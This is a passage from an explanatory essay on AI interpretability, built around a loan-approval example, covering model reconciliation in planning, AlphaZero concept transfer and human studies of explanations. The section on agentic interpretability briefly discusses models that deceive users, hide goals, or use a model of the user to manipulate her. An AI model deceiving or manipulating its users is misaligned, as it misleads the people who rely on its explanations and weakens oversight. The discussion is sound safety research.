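The loan officer's original rule approves applicants at (2,1) and (3,1), whom the bank's formula refuses. The bank can end this disagreement in two ways. A colleague could tell her that an applicant with one missed payment has to be in band 4, and she would then be right about all 12 cases. Or the bank could replace its formula with her rule, which would change two of the 12 decisions and make her right about all 12 without her learning anything.

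Both repairs make the system equally interpretable to her under the mental-model definition. Under the explanation-centred definition, replacing the formula does not make the system more interpretable, because she could already have understood the formula. Using her rule would also commit the bank to eight loans that its formula rejects, since eight of the 100 applicants in the earlier example are in band 2 or 3 with one missed payment.

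Planning researchers have studied this choice most closely, because a robot can often do the same job in several ways.

### Changing the machine

An agent that plans explicably chooses behaviour close to what its observer expects, even if that behaviour is less efficient. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) gives the example of a Mars rover watched by a Martian. A software update has just allowed the rover to carry all its rock and soil samples at once. The Martian doesn't know about the update, and also believes that the rover must send back soil and rock data from a place before taking a photograph there. Once in position, the rover needs only one action to take its photograph. The Martian expects six: sample the soil, transmit the data, drop the sample, sample the rock, transmit again and take the photograph.

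The rover can do what the Martian expects, but that isn't always possible. In another of their examples, a robot searches a damaged building on behalf of a commander outside, who has a map from before the disaster. Rubble blocks the route she expects. The plan closest to her expectations is to clear a different corridor, which is slow and would still require the robot to tell her about the blockage. The most efficient route runs through collapsed walls, and to justify it the robot would also have to report two new openings.

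### Changing the person

The alternative is model reconciliation, which Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In planning, an agent's model describes the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. A plan is optimal if no other plan reaches the goal at a lower total cost. Earlier planning systems explained their plans using their own models, which helps only a person who shares those models. The person has her own mental model of the task and expects a plan that is optimal according to it. An explanation is a set of corrections to her model that makes the agent's plan optimal in the updated version, and it need not correct her other mistakes.

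Their example is the Fetch robot, which can topple if it drives with its arm out. Suppose it has to carry a block across a room:

1. In the robot's own model, moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The cheapest plan is to pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put the block down.
2. The person thinks that moving requires neither, and that tucking the arm does nothing to the torso. She expects the robot to pick up the block, move, and put it down, so tucking the arm looks like a waste of time.
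3. There are therefore three possible corrections: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso.
4. The search starts from her mental model and tries the corrections one at a time. If she learns only that tucking lowers the torso, she still sees no reason for it. If she learns only that moving requires a lowered torso, she thinks the robot's plan can't work, because she doesn't know that tucking will lower it. If she learns only that moving requires a tucked arm, the robot's plan becomes the cheapest one she can think of.
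5. The search stops there, with an explanation of one correction. If no single correction had worked, it would have gone on to pairs, then to larger sets.

This explanation is as short as possible, but it may stop working when the person learns more. If she later hears that moving also requires a lowered torso, she will expect the robot to lower it as a separate step, and the plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues show that a different pair of corrections avoids this. If she learns from the start that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan remains optimal in her model whatever else she learns about the robot. The loan officer had a similar problem when a true sentence about one refusal led her to make a new mistake at (4,1).

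The search can take a long time, since ten differences allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of corrections. In tests on a standard block-stacking problem, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. The explanations it found were often much shorter than a full list of corrections. One to three corrections out of ten were enough in the block-stacking and rover problems, but in a set of delivery problems the person needed at least four of the five.

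There may also be several smallest sets. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some of these more than others, although they are equivalent in theory. The search also needs the person's mental model as its starting point, and Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has it. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) lets the user direct the inquiry by adding constraints to the problem. For instance, she could forbid the robot to tuck its arm and find that it then cannot deliver the block.

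### Trading explanation against cost

An agent can also do a little of each. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati have it choose the plan and explanation that minimise

number of corrections + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the agent's cheapest plan),

on condition that the plan is optimal in the person's updated mental model. The weight α states how many corrections one extra unit of cost is worth. If α is 0, the agent explains as little as it can, whatever the plan costs. If α is large, it takes its own cheapest plan and gives the shortest explanation that will justify it.

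The table applies this to averages from their experiment with the search robot. The averages don't all come from the same maps, so the table only illustrates the arithmetic. The lowest total in each column is in bold.

| Plan | Corrections | Cost | Total if α = 0.1 | Total if α = 0.3 | Total if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's cheapest | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 | 1.3 | **1.9** | 4.0 |
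| What the person expects | 0 | 16 | **1.05** | 3.15 | 10.5 |

With these figures, the robot should do what the person expects if α is below about 0.13, compromise if it is between 0.13 and 0.5, and explain in full if it is above 0.5. A low α makes sense if the robot has a poor radio link, or if the commander is directing a whole rescue and can't take in every change to the map. But the formula counts only the burden on the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues say future versions should also include the person's effort to understand the corrections.

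Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a follow-up also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested these ideas on people. In their first study, participants played the robot and corrected a teammate's outdated map to convince him that their route worked and was the best available. The 12 people given no other instructions mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another ten, who were also told to use as little information as possible, mostly gave the smallest sufficient set of corrections. Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added comments in words, some explaining why the other routes were worse.

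In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged the robot's routes on 12 maps. They earned 50 points for each correct judgement and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked were right in the great majority of cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because after a complete explanation the right answer was always that the route was optimal, so anyone who trusted the robot would have been right. But participants who received incomplete explanations also did well, so trust is unlikely to explain the whole result.

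People asked for explanations much less often when the robot's route was the best one on their own map, but even then they asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to caution, which the scoring encouraged, and partly to people being imperfect planners. A commander who hasn't worked out the best route on her map can't tell that the robot has taken it. An agent that does what she would expect after careful thought may therefore still surprise her.

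### When the person lacks the concept

A person can correct her beliefs about arms and corridors because she already knows what these are. But some systems may rely on concepts that no person has. The best evidence for this comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Much of what it learned is familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its internal activity, although it was not trained on human games.

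Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for the unfamiliar part in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They treated a concept as a direction *v* in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences that it had considered, and required that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

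at every step, where *z*⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred sequence and *z*⁻ its activity along a worse one. In other words, the concept had to be at least as strongly present when AlphaZero was following its chosen plan. Of the directions that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which keeps the concept simple.

A useful concept should be teachable, so they then trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each candidate concept and tested it on new positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. To select for novelty, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed each remaining concept better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

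Finally, they tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
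| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. "Solved" means the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement between person and machine. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the solutions may have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, though they think players at this level do so anyway. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in random positions would have helped to settle this, but Schut and colleagues made that comparison only with the artificial student, which learned much less from random positions.

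In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defence just enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost. On new puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster went from none out of four to two out of four.

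Schut and colleagues found the concept hard to put into words. They wrote that it seems to exploit an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces, and warned that this may not capture its depth. The description would fit a lot of good chess. If the grandmasters did learn the concept, they learned it from examples, and AlphaZero became more interpretable to them under the mental-model definition. Under the explanation-centred definition, it became more interpretable only if a set of solved puzzles counts as "understandable terms".

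### New words

The grandmasters are unusual learners, and most people would need to discuss an unfamiliar concept to learn it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that such discussion requires new words, some for machine concepts that people should learn and others for human concepts that machines should learn. Their premise is that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, even where they seem to agree.

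Familiar words can hide the difference between a model's concept and a human one. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit in a language model whose activity corresponded fairly well to whether a text was positive or negative, and the unit became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the unit's concept a new name, to remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't yet discovered.

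A good new word also has to be at a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be used, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues compare the word that is too specific to a complete description of a network's mechanism, and the word that is too general to testing only its outputs. As a demonstration, they added words to a language model by training only the numbers that represent each new word. Two of the words stood for human ideas about the length and variety of answers, and could be used in prompts to control them. A third stood for the model's own standard of a good answer, and helped them learn what kinds of answer it rated highly.

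One objection to coining new words is that people can describe anything new by combining old ones. Suppose the bank coined the term "clear bands" for an applicant's income band minus one and a half for each missed payment. Its whole policy would be to approve anyone with at least two clear bands. It would reject the applicant at (3,1), who has one and a half, and approve the one at (4,1), who has two and a half. Ordinary words are enough to define the term, but once the officer has learned it, she can state the policy in a few words and use the term to think about new cases. Hewitt and colleagues similarly reply that we could describe a house every time we wanted to mention one, but would then have no easy way to form the word "houseboat".

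They doubt that larger models will come to share human concepts without help, because a system that surpasses people must be able to do things people don't yet know how to do. But they concede that naming a concept doesn't teach it. A person can learn to use "clear bands" because she can understand its definition, but AlphaZero's concepts may have no definition that people can understand.

### A language model as teacher

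*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models do the teaching. In agentic interpretability, a model holds an extended conversation with its user, builds a mental model of what she knows and misunderstands, and uses it to improve her mental model of the system. It also offers help she hasn't asked for. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers examine a model's internals.

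If the loan officer had such an assistant, it might infer from her questions that she thinks one missed payment disqualifies every applicant, and show her the approval at (4,1). Model reconciliation would pick the same correction but would need her mental model in advance, whereas the assistant would infer it from their conversation. The examples Kim and colleagues give are also hypothetical. In one, a version of AlphaZero sets a chess player puzzles just beyond her ability. In another, researchers question a model while altering its internal activity, as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during an operation. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether the user has learned a machine's concept by asking her to apply it to new cases.

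They are frank about the risks:

- A conversation may miss important behaviour. Kim and colleagues consider inspective methods a better fit for high-stakes safety work, such as checking a model for hidden goals.
- The approach depends on a cooperative model. In 2025, they judged that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and saw this as a period in which people could catch up. If a model deceives its users successfully, they write, this may be the wrong tool. Questioning it while altering its internal activity might still expose contradictions.
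- Models often don't know why they behave as they do, so even a cooperative one can teach its user something false.
- A model's picture of its user can change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.
- The method is hard to evaluate, because the user's replies are part of it and no two conversations are alike. Language models could stand in for users during development, but Kim and colleagues accept that the final test has to involve people.

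A system that models its user's beliefs is also well placed to manipulate her. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) warn in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that the techniques that let an agent explain itself can also help it lie, and that people may not realise an apparently simple tool is modelling them. Model reconciliation has a partial safeguard, since every correction must agree with the agent's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a planner without this requirement could give explanations that contradict its own model. A conversation with a language model has no comparable check unless someone adds one.

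### Mistaken beliefs and limited attention

The main objection to changing the machine is that it leaves people's mistakes uncorrected. If the search robot clears a corridor to stay close to the commander's expectations, she never hears about the two new openings and may send a rescue team the long way round. A version of AlphaZero that played as grandmasters expect would have moved its bishop straight to the central square, and the grandmasters would have learned nothing from it.

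But people can't learn everything. Schut and colleagues could ask each grandmaster to study only a few dozen puzzles, and a commander in the middle of a rescue has even less time. For a single job, a slightly less efficient plan that she expects may well be better than an explanation that distracts her.

This reply is weaker when the job is repeated, because the robot does the extra work every time, while the person has to learn a correction only once. If the same corrections apply to every job and she remembers them, the earlier figures with α at 0.1 show that doing what she expects is best for one job. The compromise is better over two jobs, at 1.6 against 2.1, and a full explanation is best over six or more. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest that a robot that has just received new abilities could reveal a few at a time and otherwise behave as before, so that its users can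 update their mental models without being alarmed.

All these calculations assume that the machine's decisions are right. A doctor who objects to the pneumonia model is right, and correcting her mental model of it would not make it safe to use. The loan officer could be right too. The bank can't tell from its refusals whether people in bands 2 and 3 with one missed payment would have repaid, but it could lend to some of them to find out. If they repay as reliably as its other customers, the bank should approve such applicants for that reason, whether or not the loan officer expected it to.

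## What tests of human understanding show

The easiest way to test interpretability is to ask people whether they understand a system, but psychologists have good reasons to distrust this test. Before the loan officer heard about the refusal at (3,1), she would have said that she understood the lender's model, though her rule was wrong about two of the 12 cases.

### Why self-reports are weak evidence

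In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday objects. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including zippers and can openers. After that, they had to explain four of the items in writing, with each step causing the next. Finally, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

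People rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. General overconfidence doesn't fully explain it, because people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, adds that people do have a skeletal idea of how things work and some ability to judge whom to rely on for the rest. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining one thing can also show people that they overestimated their understanding of something unrelated.

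People may also confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. He wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. A loan officer who knows where to find the score and what to do with it might likewise report that she understands the model. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* offers the plausible conjecture that AI could make the illusion of understanding worse, because people may count what they can easily look up as something they know.

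This problem especially affects the explanation-centred definition, which requires terms "the person understands", because the obvious way to check whether she understands them is to ask her. Her answer may be wrong, since people can misjudge their understanding of neural networks just as they can misjudge their understanding of zippers.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose judging understanding by what a person can do. They reviewed work in philosophy, psychology, education and AI and grouped the abilities they found into six clusters, listed here from least to most demanding, with intervening and explaining ranked equally.

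| Ability | Example with the lender's model |
|---|---|
| Recognising | The officer reads "3" as the applicant's score |
| Assessing | She can tell when a refusal is unreasonable |
| Predicting | She knows what the model will decide about someone at (4,1) |
| Intervening | The applicant works out that reaching band 4 would get him the loan |
| Explaining | She can say how income and missed payments produced the refusal |
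| Designing | She could specify a working model of this kind herself |

The order is only a tendency. Someone who knows nothing about lending might be able to explain how the model reached a decision but not judge whether it was sensible. A person can also learn to predict what the model will do by watching its inputs and outputs, without knowing what causes them.

Krishnan had objected to accounts of this kind, arguing that an ability is more plausibly a consequence of interpretability than what interpretability is. A person may also understand something without being able to show it, or may seem to have an ability she lacks when she repeats a memorised explanation or makes a lucky guess. Speith and colleagues reply that they want a concept researchers can use, and leave the true nature of understanding to philosophers. They recommend detecting memorisation and lucky guesses by asking people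 to rephrase an explanation or predict what happens in a range of altered cases. They reject self-reports because these can't distinguish a sense of understanding from actual understanding.

The advice to use a range of cases is sound, because someone guessing by coin toss would have a 50% chance of getting one of the lender's decisions right, but only about a 2% chance of getting at least ten of the 12 right.

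### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

An early series of experiments showed that how well people predict a model's output can differ from how well they assess it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some people saw a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight features. Some saw the model's weights, while for others it was a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and, except for one unusual apartment on which the two models disagreed, the same rounded predictions. Differences in behaviour on the other apartments therefore came from how the researchers had presented the model.

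In the first experiment, participants practised on 10 apartments. For each of 12 new ones, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-feature model's weights were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. We would expect this from both definitions, since a simple explanation in everyday terms gave people a more accurate mental model.

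The eight-feature model is more of a problem for the explanation-centred definition, because it suggests that terms that are each understandable don't necessarily make an understandable explanation. Its features were also everyday ones, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Yet people who saw all eight weights were worse at predicting the model than people in the other groups, including those who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but the result appeared in both experiments that measured it.

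The most surprising result was that people who could see a model's weights corrected a large error less than people who had only the black box. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of how many bedrooms the apartment had. The researchers therefore invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, whose two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. People who saw the weights stayed closer to this inflated prediction, even though they had the information to notice the error.

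| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did seeing the weights make the error harder to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match the rest of the country | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No detectable difference |
| 4 | 800 | About half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning; no detectable difference with it |

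Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. They also considered that people who had just accurately guessed the model's inflated price might have stuck to that guess. But this can't fully explain the effect, because it returned in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess the model's prediction. The warning's success is consistent with distraction.

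People with the black box assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed that its prediction would be lower than it was. This mistake seems to have helped them, perhaps by pulling their own estimates down. They judged the apartment better despite having a less accurate mental model of the system. This result favours neither definition, since people with both the explanation and the more accurate mental model made worse decisions.

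On ordinary apartments, people followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box, though they would have done better simply to adopt either model's predictions. The third experiment confirmed this with a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $900,000, is shown the model's prediction of $1.3 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved $200,000 of the $400,000 towards the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The researchers found no significant difference in weight of advice between the two models, or between a black box and the same predictions labelled as a human expert's.

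In a pilot study for this experiment, people who could see the two-feature model gave first estimates closer to its predictions, even though they had not yet seen those predictions. They had apparently learned to price apartments as the model did. A high agreement score can therefore mean that the person has adopted the model's method, including its faults.

These experiments tested one kind of model in one domain, and the participants were lay people with no stake in the apartments. Experts with more time may do better. The researchers, for example, used the visible weights to find the flaw and invent the one-bedroom apartment that exploited it.

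### Which explanations help people predict

A linear model's weights explain it completely, but some models need post-hoc explanations. Hase and Bansal ran the first tests designed to isolate how much such explanations help people predict a model's output. The 32 participants, undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 answers in person. In the tests, one neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

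In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions for the same new inputs. The counterfactual test used altered inputs and also had a round without explanations followed by a round with them.

Students could have predicted the networks' outputs well just by giving the correct answer, because the networks were right more than 80% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs so that the network was wrong on half of them. The same precaution would matter for the lender, because if its model usually approved the people who would repay, an officer who was good at judging applicants would predict most of its decisions without knowing anything about the model.

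The study compared LIME with three other methods and a combination of all four. *Anchor* gives a rule under which the output very likely stays the same. *Prototype* shows the most similar known case. *Decision boundary* changes the input step by step until the output flips. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the students' accuracy. Its two halves group the same answers in different ways, and bold marks statistically significant changes.

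| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| *Accuracy before explanations* | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |

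Only two of the 20 changes are significant, and chance alone would produce about one in 20 at this threshold. The study was small, with margins of error of about nine points or more in most cases, so it could easily have missed modest benefits. No group saw the examples a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. LIME probably helps with records like these, but it isn't safe to assume that the other methods do.

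In one failure, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the single word "bittersweet" as the reason. The altered sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so Anchor's rule no longer applied and could not help the students predict the new rating. The altered sentence also replaced "human events" with "devoid events", and the network rated it negative. Students who had seen explanations from the various methods got only seven of 13 answers right.

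The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings but didn't clearly help the students predict the system's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with correct predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A small relationship is still possible, but ratings would be a poor substitute for testing those predictions.

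Results for images are similarly mixed. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested saliency maps and similar methods on 1,150 people. Participants learned about an image classifier from examples, with or without highlighted regions, and then predicted its output for new images. The three tasks were to discover that a classifier of huskies and wolves relied on the background, to learn how a classifier told types of leaf apart, and to understand why a general classifier confused certain objects. Highlighting helped in the first two tasks, though how much depended on the method, but no method helped in the third.

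A likely reason is that a map shows which part of the image the classifier used but not what the classifier detected there. The location is enough to show that a classifier relies on snow instead of a dog. It helps less when the classifier confuses two objects in the same place.

The methods that failed may never have explained anything in terms people understood, as a defender of the explanation-centred definition can argue. But we know this only because people couldn't predict the model, so this argument relies on the test that the mental-model definition uses.

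### Choosing explanations from a person's mistakes

If an explanation's value depends on what a person already believes, explanations chosen to suit that person should work better than ones chosen at random. *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies* (Yeung, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 488 people, some of whom completed only part of the study. A neural network had learned to distinguish two similar Japanese characters in cursive script with 85% accuracy. The researchers called the characters "moon" and "sun" symbols so that participants' knowledge of Japanese would be less likely to affect the results.

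In each of five rounds, participants saw an explanation, rated their satisfaction with it, and predicted the network's output for 12 images. These were three moons and three suns that the network classified correctly, three moons it classified as suns, and three suns it classified as moons. Participants weren't told which of their predictions were right. For some participants, the program then chose an explanation for the kind of image they had predicted worst. The others got explanations chosen at random from the same set.

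In formal terms, the program looks for the explanation *a* that maximises

*p*(*f*, *a* | *s*)

where *f* is the network and *s* is the person's current mental model. Yeung and colleagues read this as how interpretable the network and the explanation are to someone in that state. Since nobody can observe *s* directly, they represented it by the person's satisfaction and her scores on the four kinds of image. They measured success by her total score.

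Choosing explanations based on a person's mistakes made no visible difference when the explanations were saliency maps. With typical examples, or a mixture of examples and maps, the average score was higher than with random choice in every round, and with the mixture it was still rising at the end. But people varied so much that the averages are only suggestive. The results modestly support the mental-model definition, under which the right explanation depends on what a person gets wrong.

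Under this measure, two people with the same four scores have the same mental model, even if one looks at the curves of the character and the other at the thickness of the strokes. In Norman's terms, the scores are a researcher's reconstruction of a mental model, and they are very coarse.

### How people predict language models

A language model's explanation is usually a few sentences that the model wrote itself. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tests such explanations by counterfactual simulatability. In its main example, a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model will also say that penguins can fly, so the explanation has misled her if the model says they can't.

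The paper proposes two scores. *Precision* is how often the model's answers match what a reader infers from the explanation, counting only the altered questions where she can infer an answer. *Generality* is how varied those questions are. In the loan example, "The lender turns down anybody who has missed a payment" lets a reader infer the outcome in eight cases. Seven of those inferences are correct, so its precision is 88%. The officer's true sentence, "Without the missed payment the score would be 6 and the loan approved," has a precision of 100%, but it supports inferences only about (3,0) and perhaps (4,0), so it has little generality. A researcher who reported only one score could rank either explanation higher, depending on which score it was.

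The experiments covered factual questions that take several steps to answer, and judgements about which of two replies people would prefer. Explanations from the best models of the time, including GPT-4, had low precision, and the ones people found plausible were no more precise. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of therefore may not help people predict its behaviour.

Limpijankit and colleagues extended the test in 2025 from short answers to longer texts, including news summaries and medical suggestions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that they found explanations more helpful on tasks that depend on skill than on tasks that depend on knowledge. This makes sense, because if a model explains that it puts the main event first in a news summary, readers can expect the same in its next summary, but an explanation of one piece of medical advice reveals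 little about the model's knowledge of other diseases.

Mayne and colleagues' results from 2026 are more encouraging, but language models, not people, made the predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, also from 2026, argues that language models can bypass the explanation. For example, a strong model might work out the answer from the question alone. Mayne and colleagues partly guard against this by first measuring accuracy without the explanation. Still, an explanation that helps a language model may help a loan officer less, because she may read less carefully or know less about the subject.

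In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers changed the wording to reflect how confident the model actually was. All the explanations were in ordinary language, so understandable explanations did not by themselves give people an accurate picture of the model.

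Most users form expectations about a chatbot from the answers they have seen, without any explanation. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people whether a model had answered one question correctly and asked whether it would get another one right. They collected about 19,000 of these judgements across 79 tasks and found that people generalised in consistent ways that a program could learn to predict.

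These expectations affect how useful a model is, because people use them to decide when to rely on it. Suppose a user trusts a model with 20 of 100 questions, the ones that look easy to her. One model answers 90 of the 100 correctly, but all ten of its mistakes are among her 20, so it is right half the time when she uses it. Another answers only 70 correctly, including all of her 20. The weaker model is more useful to her because it succeeds and fails where she expects it to. Vafa and colleagues found a similar effect in real models. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them.

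This is the strongest result in favour of the mental-model definition. Participants received no explanations, and the harm came from a mismatch between what they expected and what the model did. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the ranking of particular models may have changed, but the mechanism would still apply to any model whose failures don't look like a person's. The study measured people's expectations about whether the model would be right, which is narrower than knowing what it will say.

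### What a prediction score misses

Most of these studies treat prediction as the sign of understanding. It is a better sign than satisfaction, but people can predict a model's behavior without knowing the reasons for it, and vice versa.

Hase and Bansal stopped students from predicting a model's answers just by guessing the true answer, but people can also predict without understanding when a model is very simple. Fürnkranz and colleagues observe that a model that always gives the most common answer is very easy to interpret and apply, though few people would accept it as an explanation of anything. Anyone could predict its output perfectly without learning why that answer is the most common.

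It is also common for people to understand a model and still score poorly. Some of the students struggled in the prediction phase to remember what they had learned from the examples, which they could no longer consult. A person using a model with eight weights may know exactly how it prices an apartment and still get the sum wrong. In cases like these, a low score reflects the limits of memory or arithmetic. Whether that counts against the model's interpretability depends on the job, because an engineer can use a calculator, but an officer with an applicant in front of her may have to answer at once.

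Researchers could separate these cases by describing a change to the model and asking people to predict its effect. Suppose the lender raises its cut-off from 4 to 5. Someone who knows the formula can work out that only the applicants at (2,0), who score exactly 4, will lose their approval. Someone who has memorised the 12 decisions could also predict all the original decisions correctly, but she can't tell which of the four approvals will be lost. A third person, who knows that the model weighs income against missed payments but not how heavily, would do worse than the memoriser on the original cases. She could still predict that the lender won't approve anyone it previously refused.

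The test is easy to run here because the cut-off has a plain meaning. In a large neural network, researchers would first have to find a part whose role they could describe to a participant, so they can use the test only where someone already understands part of the mechanism.
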